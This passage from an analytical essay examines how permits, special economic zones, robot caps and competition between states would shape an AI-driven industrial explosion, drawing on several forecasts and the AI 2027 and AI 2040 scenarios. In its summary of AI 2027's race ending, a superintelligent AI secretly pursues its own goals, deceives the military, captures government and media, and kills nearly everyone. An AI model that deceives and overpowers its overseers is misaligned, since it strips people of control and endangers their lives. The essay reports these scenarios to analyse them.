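The differences between these methods matter for predicting the effect of a particular law, such as one that made every new factory wait eighteen months for a permit.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, an average delay of eighteen months would cut growth from 79% a year to 47%, or from 40% to 28%. Like the fixed-lag formula, the equation overstates the effect if firms spend little while they wait. The review is the only one of the three to estimate how likely governments are to stop growth, but its range of 10–33% does not distinguish a ban from a buildup of slow permits.

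The nearest equivalent to legal delay in GATE would be a higher adjustment cost. At the top of the recommended range, the surcharge for adding 30% to the capital stock rises from 15% to 30%. The planner can expand immediately by paying the surcharge, but paying more would not shorten a legal waiting period, so GATE would probably understate the delay.

Denain and Rivière's forecast for 2030 would change most. They allow about two years of full-speed humanoid production after demand surges at the end of 2027, because manufacturers would spend much of the first year building factories. Another eighteen months of delay would cut those two years to about six months. Most humanoids made in 2030 would then come from converted car plants and factories that already had permits, so the forecast would depend heavily on whether the new rule covered conversions.

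## The AI Futures Project's scenarios: zones that waive rules and zones that cap growth

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, treats regulation as something governments decide during the story. Two of its scenarios put AI-run factories in special economic zones, but for opposite purposes. In *AI 2027* (2025), governments waive the ordinary rules inside the zones so that robots multiply faster. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), governments keep AI-run industry inside the zones and limit how many robots firms can make there.

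*AI 2027* is meant as a prediction, although the group added in November 2025 that it considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI and that its median estimates were somewhat later. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee of company managers and officials votes on whether to keep using an AI system that seems to be working against its makers. They keep using it in the race ending, and shut it down and rebuild in the slowdown ending.

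### Who waives the rules, and why

By mid-2028 in the race ending, OpenBrain, the fictional leading AI company, has a superintelligent system called Agent-5 that secretly pursues its own goals. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and Chinese systems make the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both governments then set up zones for new factories and laboratories, where an AI does the planning and "red tape is waived". Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and workers who have lost their jobs to AI move in for the high pay.

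In the slowdown ending, the AI advising the American president is loyal, but the president still chooses to race China, and in February 2028 both countries announce zones free of the usual rules. In both endings, the governments grant the exemptions because they fear each other. The group evidently thinks that rivalry is enough to cause this, without an AI tricking anyone into it.

Neither ending names a law that a government waives or explains how it would do so. Waiving laws would be easier in China, which has used special economic zones since 1980. Tesla's Shanghai plant, for example, is in a district with its own rules. The United States has foreign-trade zones, which change customs duties, and opportunity zones, which change taxes, but no zones that lift environmental and safety law. Congress would probably have to create such a zone, and states and counties, which control most land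 use, could fight it in court.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) deals with lawsuits once, in a different context. In its slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct industry for national defence, to close the AI projects of OpenBrain's American rivals and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain. A note explains that this works because the rivals' leaders agree not to sue in return for places in the merged project. The neighbours of a new steelworks would be harder to win over, because there are more of them and nobody is offering them a comparable role.

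Outside the zones, the law still applies. New medicines arrive every week in 2028 and go through the Food and Drug Administration faster than ever, but still very slowly. Late in 2029 the zones fill up, and governments create more around the world. By early 2030 the robots have filled those too, along with large parts of the ocean, and the AI still has to ask permission to build where people live. It gets it easily because it has captured the government and the media, and a few months later it kills nearly everyone.

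### A million robots a month

The scenario bases its robot figures on car production. Americans build about a million cars a month, so it supposes that buying and converting a tenth of the car plants would be enough to make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, worth $10 trillion by then, can pay for the plants with a fraction of a percent of its shares. In the slowdown ending, it starts in February 2028 and expects to make a million robots a month by the middle of the year. In the race ending, the zones reach that rate by the end of 2028.

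One robot per car is a cautious rule in terms of materials, since a car weighs well over a ton and a humanoid robot usually weighs less than 100 kilograms, but it is much less cautious about parts. If all 100,000 robots a month were humanoids with the joints that Denain and Rivière describe, they would need about 7 million planetary reducers a year, more than twice what the world makes now. A million a month would need 24 times present output. But the scenario's total is hard to check because it also includes autonomous vehicles and specialised factory equipment, many of which don't need these gears. Under a loose enough definition of "robot", the world already makes about four million a month, mostly vacuum cleaners and drones.

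The timing is the boldest part of the scenario. Denain and Rivière expect an American car plant to take 6 to 10 months to convert, but the slowdown ending allows about four months for both the first conversions and a further tenfold increase. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is faster than any past conversion. It justifies the speed by arguing that nearly a million superintelligent systems would direct the work, telling each worker over a phone what to install and tracking every supplier's deliveries. It also cites a remark by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time, but says it takes the remark with "a massive grain of salt".

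That data centre, in Memphis, ran on gas turbines that the company had started before it held an air permit for them. The county treated the turbines as temporary, but environmental lawyers argued that the company had needed a permit from the start. Some of the speed that the scenario credits to good management may have come from not waiting for a permit.

Waiving rules probably matters little for these first robots, because conversions need few new permits. It probably matters more once the zones start building on empty land.

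### Doubling in about a year

The group estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year if they were fully autonomous. Trade speeds this up because a young robot economy can buy or cannibalise machines, steel and electronics from the human one. This effect shrinks as the robot economy grows and needs more than people can sell it.

The main evidence for the one-year figure is a rough estimate of how long a car factory takes to produce its own weight in cars. The Empire State Building weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. Tesla's Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 590,000 tons. It makes about 750,000 cars a year, weighing about two tons each, for a total of 1.5 million tons. At that rate, the plant produces its own weight in less than five months, and the group concludes that a fully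 robotic economy might reproduce itself in less than a year.

The calculation leaves out most of what a car needs, because the steel, glass and battery materials come from other companies' mills and mines, which would also have to double. Cars and factories also can't be compared ton for ton, because presses and machine tools are harder to make than concrete floors. Binder's input-output tables include the suppliers and give a doubling time of 1.1 years with plants running as they do now, which supports the scenario's figure better than its own calculation does.

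The group also mentions insects, which can double in weeks, and imagines engineered algae that doubles twice a day, but it uses neither in the story. Economic growth in the story speeds up about thirtyfold over a few years, cutting the doubling time from twenty years to seven or eight months.

Binder, like Davidson and Hadshar, also estimates a one-year doubling with no time allowed for approvals, which is the condition the zones create. By the one-sector formula, an economy that would double in a year takes about 19 months if each new plant has to wait an extra year with its materials already committed, and about two years if it has to wait two. So the waiver saves roughly seven months to a year on each doubling, or less if firms can file their applications early.

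Ordinary permitting would still delay anything the zones had to bring in from outside. The group assumes the robot economy will rely on human mines at first, and that by the time it outgrows them, AI systems will have found new deposits and designed machines to strip-mine the seabed. A government can put a factory zone in any desert, but a mining zone has to go where the ore is, even if people object. Mining the international seabed requires a contract from the International Seabed Authority, at least for companies from its member states, which include China but not the United States.

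### Why regulation comes up late

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the forecasters' material as a story, explains in his Astral Codex Ten post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* why regulation has so little effect on the scenario's timeline. Sceptics expect scarce computing power to slow progress in AI, and factory build times and regulations to slow its spread through the economy. AI would then get a little better, automate a little more, and use the gains to get a little better again, so the whole process would take decades.

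In *AI 2027*, AI researchers find better algorithms without needing many more chips, and within about a year they produce superintelligence in data centres while the outside world looks much as it did. Factory regulation does not slow this work, because it requires no new factories. When the AI systems turn to the physical economy, they face the same permits and building times as anyone else, but by then they are superintelligent and have a great deal of money and influence.

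This postpones the legal bottleneck but doesn't remove it. It also gives the company seeking permission more influence. A robot maker with slightly better software applies to a planning office like any other firm, but a company that appears to hold the balance of military power can go to the president. Alexander thinks such a company would get money, because investors would want a share; factories, because OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all American car makers except Tesla combined; and government support. He argues that if full automation meant growth of 50% a year and half-hearted automation 25%, a country that delayed for more than a year or so while China pressed ahead would be committing slow suicide.

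His own numbers are less alarming than that. A country that grew at 25% for one year while its rival grew at 50% would end up about a sixth smaller than if it had kept pace, and the rival would need nearly four years to double its lead. That leaves a legislature time to write and debate a law on zones, but not to hold ten years of environmental hearings. Alexander also expects superintelligent AI to be better at persuasion than any lobbyist, but he thinks the scenario doesn't depend on this.

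Alexander's historical example is Willow Run, the bomber factory that Ford built for the American government in the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, it was making a bomber an hour. Alexander credits nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. By a common account, local law still affected the factory's design, because the assembly line turned a right angle to keep the building out of a county with higher taxes. *AI 2027* supposes that AI could do in one year what 1940s officials did in three, and the notes put the speedup at about five times. Alexander says he is sceptical of this part but can object only on vague grounds.

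He is also more specific than the scenario about where the zones would be. Later zones could go on empty land, because machines can operate in a desert. The first factories would be converted car plants in ordinary cities, staffed by people, and he suggests small zones covering a few blocks of Detroit. A zone that size would make it easier to waive rules on construction and working hours, but the residents around it could vote and sue.

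### Plan A: zones for counting robots

Plan A is a recommendation for a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the plan, the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030. Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* describes two outcomes the plan is meant to prevent: people losing control of AI, and a few executives, officials or states gaining a temporary monopoly over superintelligence. Kokotajlo told Axios that a good policy is worth recommending even to people who probably won't listen.

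Most of the agreement concerns computing. Inspectors audit data centres, and the two countries jointly control the supply of chips. The agreement also caps the number of robots. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, this cap helps to stop a country from quickly rebuilding its chip factories if the deal collapses, and it may also soften the shock to jobs.

Under the terms the review quotes, the countries in the deal confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, with monitoring similar to the data centres'. They limit growth in robot and computing production to fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States is capped at 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips, and permits to add robots cost about $200,000 each.

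The zone in *AI 2027* is exempt from rules that apply outside it, whereas the zone in Plan A is the only area where AI-run industry is legal, and it exists mainly so that inspectors can count what is inside. The closest equivalent to Plan A's zone in the earlier scenario is the compound that China builds around its largest nuclear power plant in 2026, where the government gathers researchers and chips under heavy security.

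### How fast the cap lets robots multiply

A stock that grows fourfold in a year doubles every six months. That is a strange speed limit for a plan that aims to slow things down, since it is faster than nearly every forecast covered so far. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, where Binder lets engineers redesign factories for robots, arrives at about the same rate:

| | Growth in one year | Doubling time |
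|---|---|---|
| Robot production today, average across all types | 1.3-fold | 3 years |
| Binder, present methods, plants running around the clock, all costs except consumption | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| *AI 2027*, zones without outside trade | 2-fold | 1 year |
| Binder, factories redesigned for robots | 3.6- to 4.1-fold | 6 to 6½ months |
| Plan A, cap on robots and computing | 4-fold | 6 months |
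| Plan A, American output from 2033 | 1.8-fold | 14 months |

The first row is the average that Denain and Rivière found for current production. At that rate, a fourfold cap would have no noticeable effect. It would matter only if demand for robots had surged and factories were switching over to make them.

The last row comes from the plan's own economic forecast. The review reports that American output growth reaches a little over 80% a year in 2033 and stays there through 2039. This is almost exactly Binder's rate for an economy that keeps today's production methods and faces no legal limits. According to a footnote to the plan, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year, and would grow more without the limits on AI and robots. So in the plan's forecast, a restricted economy grows about as fast as other forecasters expect an unrestricted one to grow.

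The cap limits the number of robots and chips but doesn't directly limit output. Output grows more slowly than the robots because it also depends on slower-growing things such as power stations, mines, buildings and human workers. The number of robots could not keep growing this much faster than output for long. If the American cap went on rising fourfold every year from 80 million in 2032, it would reach 1.3 trillion robots in 2039, nearly 4,000 for each American, while output rose only about 60-fold. Long before then, either an extra robot would have nothing useful to do or the governments would have had to lower the cap's growth rate.

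It isn't obvious from the wording whether the 80 million is the number of robots in the country or the number that firms may make in a year. The terms apply the fourfold rate to production and the figure of 80 million simply to robots. The choice makes no difference to the doubling time, because a stock that consists almost entirely of recent production grows as fast as production does. It does change the amounts:

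- If 80 million is the stock, there were 20 million robots a year earlier and firms added 60 million.
- If 80 million is a year's output, the total stock is about 107 million, counting the smaller output of earlier years.

Binder assumes that a robot does the work of about four full-time employees, and Davidson and Hadshar's assumptions imply that it does the work of six average workers. At those rates, 80 million robots would do the work of 320 to 480 million people, two to three times the number of Americans employed today.

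Reaching the cap on computing would also require a great deal of construction. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 5 billion of them would need 3.5 terawatts, not counting cooling. The American power system has a capacity of about 1.3 terawatts. Chips in 2032 will be more efficient, but even if they do five times as much work per watt, they would use the equivalent of half of that capacity. The plan's limit on computing may matter less than ordinary approvals for power plants and transmission lines, unless the zones cover those too.

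### What a permit costs and what it controls

The $200,000 permit may hold growth back less than its price suggests, because figures from other forecasts imply that a robot could still pay for itself within a year. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that an American robot's work would be worth about $240,000 a year at today's wages. At those figures, a robot would pay for itself in six and a half weeks without a permit, and in eleven and a half months with one, which raises its cost to $230,000.

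A one-year payback is still very short, and most companies would gladly make such an investment, so a fixed charge of $200,000 would not stop the growth. If owners spent everything their robots earned on more robots at $230,000 each, the stock would grow about 2.8-fold a year (a continuous rate of 1.04). If better software then doubled what each robot earned, the stock would grow about eightfold a year, and the government would have to keep raising the charge to hold growth back.

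Under a cap, by contrast, the government fixes the number of permits, and their price changes until buyers want exactly that many. If the cost of a robot body fell from $30,000 to $15,000, buyers could pay $15,000 more for a permit, but the cap would keep the number of robots the same. The permit price reflects how much firms want more robots than the cap allows.

The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* thinks $200,000 is too low a price for a permit, given the plan's other assumptions. It is too low by present-day standards. A permit to run a robot that earned a steady $240,000 a year for ten years would be worth about $1.8 million at 5% interest. But interest rates would be far higher in an economy that grew by 80% a year, because investors could get similar returns elsewhere. A robot's earnings would also fall as tens of millions more came into use. A buyer who expected both might reasonably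 pay less than one year's earnings for a permit.

If the government sold the permits, 60 to 80 million of them at $200,000 each would bring in $12 to $16 trillion a year, or $35,000 to $47,000 for each American. Robot permits alone could pay for most or all of the plan's Citizen's Dividend, a payment to everyone of $45,000 in 2032. Because the money would go to the public instead of the robot makers, the public would have a reason to defend the system. It would also have a reason to want a higher cap, as long as selling more permits brought in more money.

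### Whether the cap would bind

The reviewer expects the robot cap to slow growth significantly. He guesses that output would grow 30 to 60% a year under the weaker restrictions he thinks likely, doubling every 1.5 to 2.5 years.

A limit of fourfold growth a year could hold firms back and make permits expensive early in the expansion. Robots start as a tiny part of industry, so at first their number can grow much faster than the economy as a whole, as firms convert car plants and electronics factories. Denain and Rivière think that 5 to 10 million humanoids a year worldwide is plausible by the end of 2030 if parts makers expand aggressively. Quadrupling that twice gives 80 to 160 million worldwide in 2032. An American cap of 80 million is at the bottom of that range, so permits would be scarce only if American factories did very well or other kinds of robot took up a large share of the permits.

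Later, robots would be a large part of industry and could not multiply much faster than the plants, mines and power stations that support them. Binder's highest rate for redesigned factories is 2 a year. By the one-sector formula, a lag of only six months on new plant would slow growth to about threefold a year, already below the cap. Firms would then have more permits than they could use, and their price would fall towards zero.

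A permit price of $200,000 in 2032 therefore implies that planning offices, environmental reviews, grid connections and other constraints are not holding robot makers back very much. Plan A replaces many slow legal procedures with a single explicit limit, at least inside the zones. If the ordinary procedures still applied there, they could slow robot makers more than the treaty's cap does, and the cap would then have little effect.

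### Whether anyone would agree to it

The reviewer calls the robot cap the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. There is no obvious way to divide the robots. He says a cap in proportion to population would reduce China's lead over the United States. A cap based on the number each country already has would favour China, and the United States would object. The countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. Under a loose definition, vacuum cleaners and drones would use up much of the American allowance, while a narrow one would give firms a reason to build machines just outside it. Factory equipment is the hardest case, because an automated assembly line has no clear number of robots in it.

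He also expects disagreement at home, with Democrats wanting low caps to protect jobs and Republicans wanting high ones to create wealth. His median forecast for a large shock to employment without regulation is 2031, so a cap in 2032 would come late for protecting jobs. He suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement and adding them a year or two later, partly because the danger of a country rebuilding its chip factories is small at first and grows with time.

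Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to the whole bargain because it would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington would find hardest to accept. Friedman argues that an agreement that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees that a deal both sides could accept would be hard to find, but notes that the scenario shifts the two countries' shares of robots to make one easier to reach. He adds that many treaties looked impossible until shortly before the parties signed them.

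One objection Zvi collects comes from the software entrepreneur Kyle Corbitt, who doubts that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in their country in 2030, as the scenario describes. Zvi doesn't see this as an especially hard part of the problem if the terms are good enough. Tesla's experience at Grünheide gives Corbitt some support, since the company brought a popular technology and thousands of jobs and still had to answer hundreds of objections. In *AI 2027*, fear of an enemy makes zones easy to create, but a zone in Plan A would have to win over its neighbours without that fear.

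The AI Futures Project also describes a complete halt, called Plan S, but rejects it because it thinks the halt would not last. Its preferred deal allows continued growth and pays people a dividend, so that voters and governments have something to lose by leaving. This probably explains why the cap on growth is so generous.

It also makes a later collapse more dangerous. In a discussion under Zvi's post on LessWrong, a reply from the project's side put the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly weaken before 2040 at about 50%. The cap would end with the deal, and each country would keep every robot it had legally built. Davidson makes a similar complaint about computing power, which he fears would feed a much faster race once the restrictions were gone. The reviewer mentions provisions for bombing the robots or making them destroy themselves, and asks how reliable those would be. If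 they failed, a country with 80 million robots would begin an unrestricted expansion from a far larger base than anyone has today, and whether it could outgrow the rest of the world would become a practical question.

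## Whether the most permissive jurisdiction would set the pace

Forecasters who leave permits and bans out of their calculations mostly justify this by citing competition between governments. Binder argues that if one American state blocks the robots through regulation, investors will build in the next state, which will collect the profits. If the United States gives up the technology and China does not, China will soon have a far larger industrial base. If both refuse, they will still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI systems, and the temptation will never go away. He concludes that "someone would say yes." Davidson and Hadshar add a military motive, because they expect rival states to compete for the weapons that cheap physical labour would make possible.

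The argument that the most permissive jurisdiction would set the pace is weakest for American states. Congress passed its 1970 pollution and workplace-safety laws partly to stop states from attracting factories with laxer rules, and a firm that moves from California to Texas still has to obey them. The argument is stronger for countries, because they have no common legislature.

A permissive country could set the pace for the world by growing until it made up most of the world's industry, or its growth could lead other governments to relax their rules. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long the first would take. The second could happen much sooner, but it depends on what other governments believe and fear.

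### What a two-year lead is worth

Binder says that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. This is right if the two countries start at equal size. If the follower then adopts the same methods, both grow at the same rate and the leader stays four times as large.

The gap would open slowly, though, because the first doubling of energy output takes about four years in Binder's transition model. After two years the leader would have less than twice the energy output of a rival that had done nothing, and the gap would reach fourfold only after both had built up their heavy industry. Slow permits in the leading country would also shrink the gap. If every plant had to wait for a review like Grünheide's before construction could start, a two-year lead would give the leader only 1.9 times its rival's energy output.

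The size of a lead also depends on how the leader can use it. RAND, an American research institute, models competition over human-level AI between two economies that differ in technology, hardware and how widely they use the technology. In the model, the economy with better technology uses it more widely, learns from that use and earns money to buy more hardware. The outcomes depend on how quickly investment can grow and how much hardware limits deployment, and permits could affect both.

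A small country gains much less from a head start. Suppose a country with 1% of world output begins two years before the United States, which has about a quarter. It would grow to the equivalent of 4% by the time the United States started, and at equal growth rates it would remain about a sixth of the American size. It would need a lead of 4.6 years to match the United States. The competition argument therefore implies far more pressure on the United States and China to keep up with each other than with a small state.

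### How long a small zone would need

Much the same arithmetic applies to a small area that exempts factories from the usual rules, such as the zones in *AI 2027*. If the area starts with 1% of world output and the rest of the world stands still, its output has to grow 99-fold to match everyone else's combined. That is 6.6 doublings, or 6.6 years if it doubles every year. An area that starts with 0.1% needs 10 years. If the rest of the world keeps growing at 3% a year, the times rise only to 6.9 and 10.4 years.

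| Starting share of world output | Doubles every year | Doubles every two years | Doubles every year at first, then accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (about the United States) | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 13 years | 4.7 years |
| 0.5% (about the United Arab Emirates) | 7.6 years | 15 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 20 years | 5.4 years |

The last column uses Davidson and Hadshar's middle assumption, that the doubling time halves after every three doublings. A small start then causes much less delay, because the extra doublings come at the end, when each takes only weeks. But the column also assumes that producers in the zone learn from their own production and that nothing outside the zone slows down.

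Binder gets a similar result from a different starting point. He supposes investors put a share of each year's American output into an automated sector that starts from nothing and reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13% of GDP, about what Americans now invest in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve. Cutting the share from 13% to 0.1% means halving it about seven times and delays the doubling by about seven years, so each halving adds about a year, roughly the time the automated sector takes to double.

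Starting with less plant does not change the zone's eventual growth rate, which depends on how quickly existing plant can make more. A factory that copies itself in a year does so however many other factories there are. If the zone starts with half as much plant, it needs just one more doubling to reach any given size.

These are best cases because they assume the zone already has the right mix of industries. The Emirates produce half a per cent of world output, but this is largely oil, trade and property, and the country has a far smaller share of the world's machine tools. It would have to import the machines or spend years learning to make them. Other governments would also have time to react. After three years of yearly doubling, a zone that began with 1% of world output would produce about 7%, enough to alarm its rivals but far too little to overpower them.

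### Machines, chips and power from elsewhere

Binder holds that the automated sector needs nothing from the rest of the economy. This fairly describes his model, which includes everything from mines to chip plants, but no zone, and probably no country, has all of them. Davidson's essay for Forethought gives the example of chips, whose production spans many countries. A country cut off from the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, would have to rediscover what ASML knows.

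Davidson supposes, for illustration, that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. An economy that doubled yearly would make up the loss in about 19 months, and he thinks a government set on dominance might accept that. But he has in mind a country with more than half of world output. A zone with 1% of world output has fewer industries to fall back on, and without chips its robots would have nothing to control them. A stockpile of chips would not last long, because an economy that doubles every year has to install as many chips in the next year as it already has.

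If its suppliers are willing to sell, a small zone can grow for several years before it runs into their limits. A zone that starts by buying 1% of the world's transformers and doubles its purchases every year needs 8% after three years, 32% after five, and all of them before the end of the seventh. By then, the regulated world's factories, mines and permit offices would limit the zone too, unless it had learned to make its own transformers.

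Some of these limits already exist. In *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Fist (2025) proposes areas of the United States where the government would speed up the building of very large data centres. It would use emergency powers to shorten or waive federal environmental review and seek national-security exemptions from the Endangered Species Act. But Fist also reports that a large transformer takes one to two years to arrive, that the biggest maker of gas turbines has reportedly sold out beyond 2030, and that a new transmission line takes ten years on average. He proposes that the government move the zones' orders for turbines and transformers to the front of the queue. That works for a few zones inside a large country, at the expense of other customers, but a small state has no such power over foreign manufacturers.

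Existing factories also attract investment, whatever the local rules. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to sell their systems abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. AI systems would tell German workers how to make robots in German plants, and the new technology would spread from there. The first wave of production would then go where factories already exist, even in countries like Germany that are far from the most permissive. Lax rules would matter more once firms needed new sites.

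### Export controls, tariffs and force

Tariffs would do little harm to a zone that reinvested its own output, except by making its imports harder to pay for. Export controls are a more serious threat. The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China, and since 2019 the Dutch government has not let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines there. Even China has struggled to replace that equipment, and a small state would do worse.

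Davidson doubts that such controls would last in a world with human-level AI. Companies would lose revenue to competitors in other countries, spies and hackers would steal designs, and a buyer with one robot could take it apart. He thinks stopping the spread would take a large, well-coordinated government effort. But he is considering whether a leading country could keep its technology to itself permanently. A bloc that wanted to stop one zone would only have to withhold chips and machine tools from it for the six to ten years when it was still small.

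The bloc would also have to stay united. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, enough in principle to outgrow everyone else as a group. If those countries adopted common rules for robot factories and refused to supply anyone who broke them, the most permissive jurisdiction could trade only with countries that produce less than half of world output. However, China is outside that group and makes many of the parts that robots need, so a permissive zone with Chinese backing would be much harder to stop.

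Large states could also bomb a zone. A steelworks cannot be hidden or moved, and in 1981 Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor that it feared would help Iraq build nuclear weapons. The threat is weaker against a nuclear power. In an exchange on LessWrong under the Forethought essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, points out that the United States has an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's and still cannot force the North Korean government to do much. Davidson replies that a country with a huge economic lead would gain a technological lead too, and might eventually destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they could be used.

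Winter-Levy's point partly weakens the competition argument, because a government has less reason to copy a rival's lax rules if its nuclear weapons can keep it safe while the rival outgrows it. But the government would have to believe that its weapons would survive. The outline of Davidson and MacAskill's Forethought conversation suggests that reaching twice a rival's GDP could bring thirty years of technological advantage, and a defence ministry that accepted that estimate would probably not want to wait to find out whether its weapons would survive.

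### The advantage of authoritarian states

MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an industrial explosion would favour authoritarian countries for two reasons. A dictator can force people to consume less so that the country can build more factories, as Stalin did. A dictator can also remove environmental rules at will, whereas Britain or the United States would have to negotiate each change. In the Forethought conversation, he and Davidson consider whether such a regime could lose the race to build human-level AI and still become the dominant industrial power.

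The savings advantage seems modest at first. In Binder's transition model without construction lags, an economy that reinvests 30% of its output takes only about 17 months longer to double its energy output than one that reinvests nearly everything above today's consumption. The difference grows later, when a high savings rate raises growth every year. Binder expects competition to push democracies toward reinvesting most of their output too, which would narrow the gap.

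Soviet growth faded in the 1970s and 1980s while investment stayed high. One common explanation is that the country kept adding machines when it had few extra workers to run them. Full automation would remove that limit, so the slowdown is weaker evidence against MacAskill than it first seems.

Growth depends on more than saving. Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump's personalist rule* reports research that finds no clear growth penalty for autocracies in general, but it also describes a "personalist penalty" for regimes built around one ruler. This complicates MacAskill's savings argument, which relies on a single person being able to choose. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues on Chicago Booth's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable* that centralised states are good at scaling up known technology and decentralised ones at finding new technology. On this view,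 centralised states should be good at copying factories, but decentralised ones should gain ground if the doubling time shortens because engineers keep improving the robots.

The regulatory advantage is also easy to exaggerate. Brandenburg gave early permission to build, which removed most of the difference that Shanghai's faster approvals would have made to the doubling time. Democracies can move quickly when their governments want a factory, but they are slower with projects that have no political backing, and an economy that doubles every year would need thousands of those.

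South Korea, a democracy, is trying to achieve such speed through legislation. The Korea Times' *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects* reports that in August 2026 the government announced plans for special zones for chip plants, robotics and AI data centres. The law would streamline licences, approvals and environmental assessments and speed up power and water supplies, and President Lee Jae Myung wants officials to carry out the steps in parallel. Projects would still need the assessments, and the site of the main chip cluster still has a military airport, whose functions the government expects to move by 2028.

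An authoritarian ruler may not want an industrial explosion. Binder compares a fully automated country to a petrostate, whose rulers can ignore the public because they don't need its taxes or labour. Some rulers would find that attractive, but others would worry about tens of millions of unemployed factory workers, or about whoever controlled the robots.

### Where countries held back, and where one went ahead

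The chance that at least one government would allow an automated economy depends heavily on how independently governments decide. Suppose twenty countries could host one and each has a 2% chance of allowing it in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty refuse for ten years is less than 2%. If they all make the same decision, with a single 2% chance each year for the whole group, the chance that all refuse is 82%.

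MacAskill gave 80,000 Hours evidence that governments do follow one another, which he considers the strongest argument for a slowdown. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, an international outcry followed and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Scientists have probably been able to clone humans for some time, but no country has encouraged it. MacAskill suggests that something similar could slow industry without a treaty, through many small restrictions such as environmental rules.

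His other example, the pandemic, is weaker. He says that nobody could buy a COVID vaccine on the open market and that no country ran trials in which researchers deliberately infected volunteers. But Pakistan allowed private sales in 2021, and British researchers infected volunteers the same year. In both cases one government departed from most others, as Binder would expect, although the others did not quickly copy it.

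Cloning is also a poor test because it offers a government almost no money or military power. Nuclear power offered more. France built most of its reactors in about fifteen years and now gets around two-thirds of its electricity from them, while the United States almost stopped ordering new ones and Germany closed its last three in 2023. France's willingness to build did not set the pace for the rest of the world, and nuclear power's share of world electricity has fallen by about half since the 1990s. Cheap electricity gave France an advantage, but its neighbours could live without it, and it never compounded because reactors do not build more reactors.

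Supersonic airliners needed permission at both ends of a route. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, other countries had similar rules, and airlines flew only 14 Concordes, mostly across the Atlantic. A lenient country could not have saved the business, because passengers wanted to fly to New York. The American ban had been in place for more than fifty years when President Trump ordered regulators to lift it in June 2025. An automated economy that produced mainly for its own use would need other countries' permission only to sell enough abroad to pay for its first machines.

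Heavy industry fits Binder's argument better. The Mountain Pass mine in California was once the world's main source of rare-earth metals. It closed in 2002 after waste water spills and years of cheap Chinese competition. China now refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply, so its export licences are a problem for foreign robot makers. Lax pollution rules were one reason for the shift to China, along with low wages and state support. But the shift took about two decades, and China tightened its own rules as it grew richer.

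MacAskill thinks diminishing returns to wealth make people everywhere more cautious. By the estimates he cites, an average American on $60,000 a year is two-thirds of the way to the best life money can buy, so rich countries have less to gain from further growth than poor ones. The first government to accept robot factories might therefore be a fairly poor one, with the most to gain and the least equipment. He still doubts that restraint would last. As the technology improved, the pressure to abandon restraint would grow, until many countries could build a factory that copied itself every month.

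The fastest recent example of an industry moving to more permissive places is Bitcoin mining, in which warehouses of computers compete to earn the digital currency. China hosted nearly half of it when the government banned it in 2021. The network lost about half its computing power within weeks but recovered by the end of the year, as miners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. They could not move the power stations the machines needed, and Kazakhstan soon ran short of electricity and cut many miners off.

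## Critics who expect law and institutions to set the pace

Even a government that welcomed robot factories would have to see them through construction, and several economists and computer scientists doubt that this could happen quickly anywhere. They point to how slowly organisations change, and to the permits, liability rules and lawsuits that already hold up physical projects. Their arguments combine three claims that need different evidence:

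- Law could delay the start. Firms and agencies would take years or decades to let AI and robots do the work, and growth would stay normal until then.
- Law could lower the growth rate. Factories would build more factories, but each doubling would take longer.
- Law could prevent the explosion, so that growth never rose far above today's.

The critics seldom say which of these they mean, and the forecasters' replies sometimes answer a different one.

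### Adoption at the speed of organisations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the most general case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to spread about as slowly. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and use then spreads through society, sometimes only after firms and laws have changed. A laboratory breakthrough does little to speed up the later steps.

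Law matters most for uses of AI where mistakes can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. They attribute much of the lag to safety concerns, because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, which had learned in development from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, missed two-thirds of cases. Regulators often enforce this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

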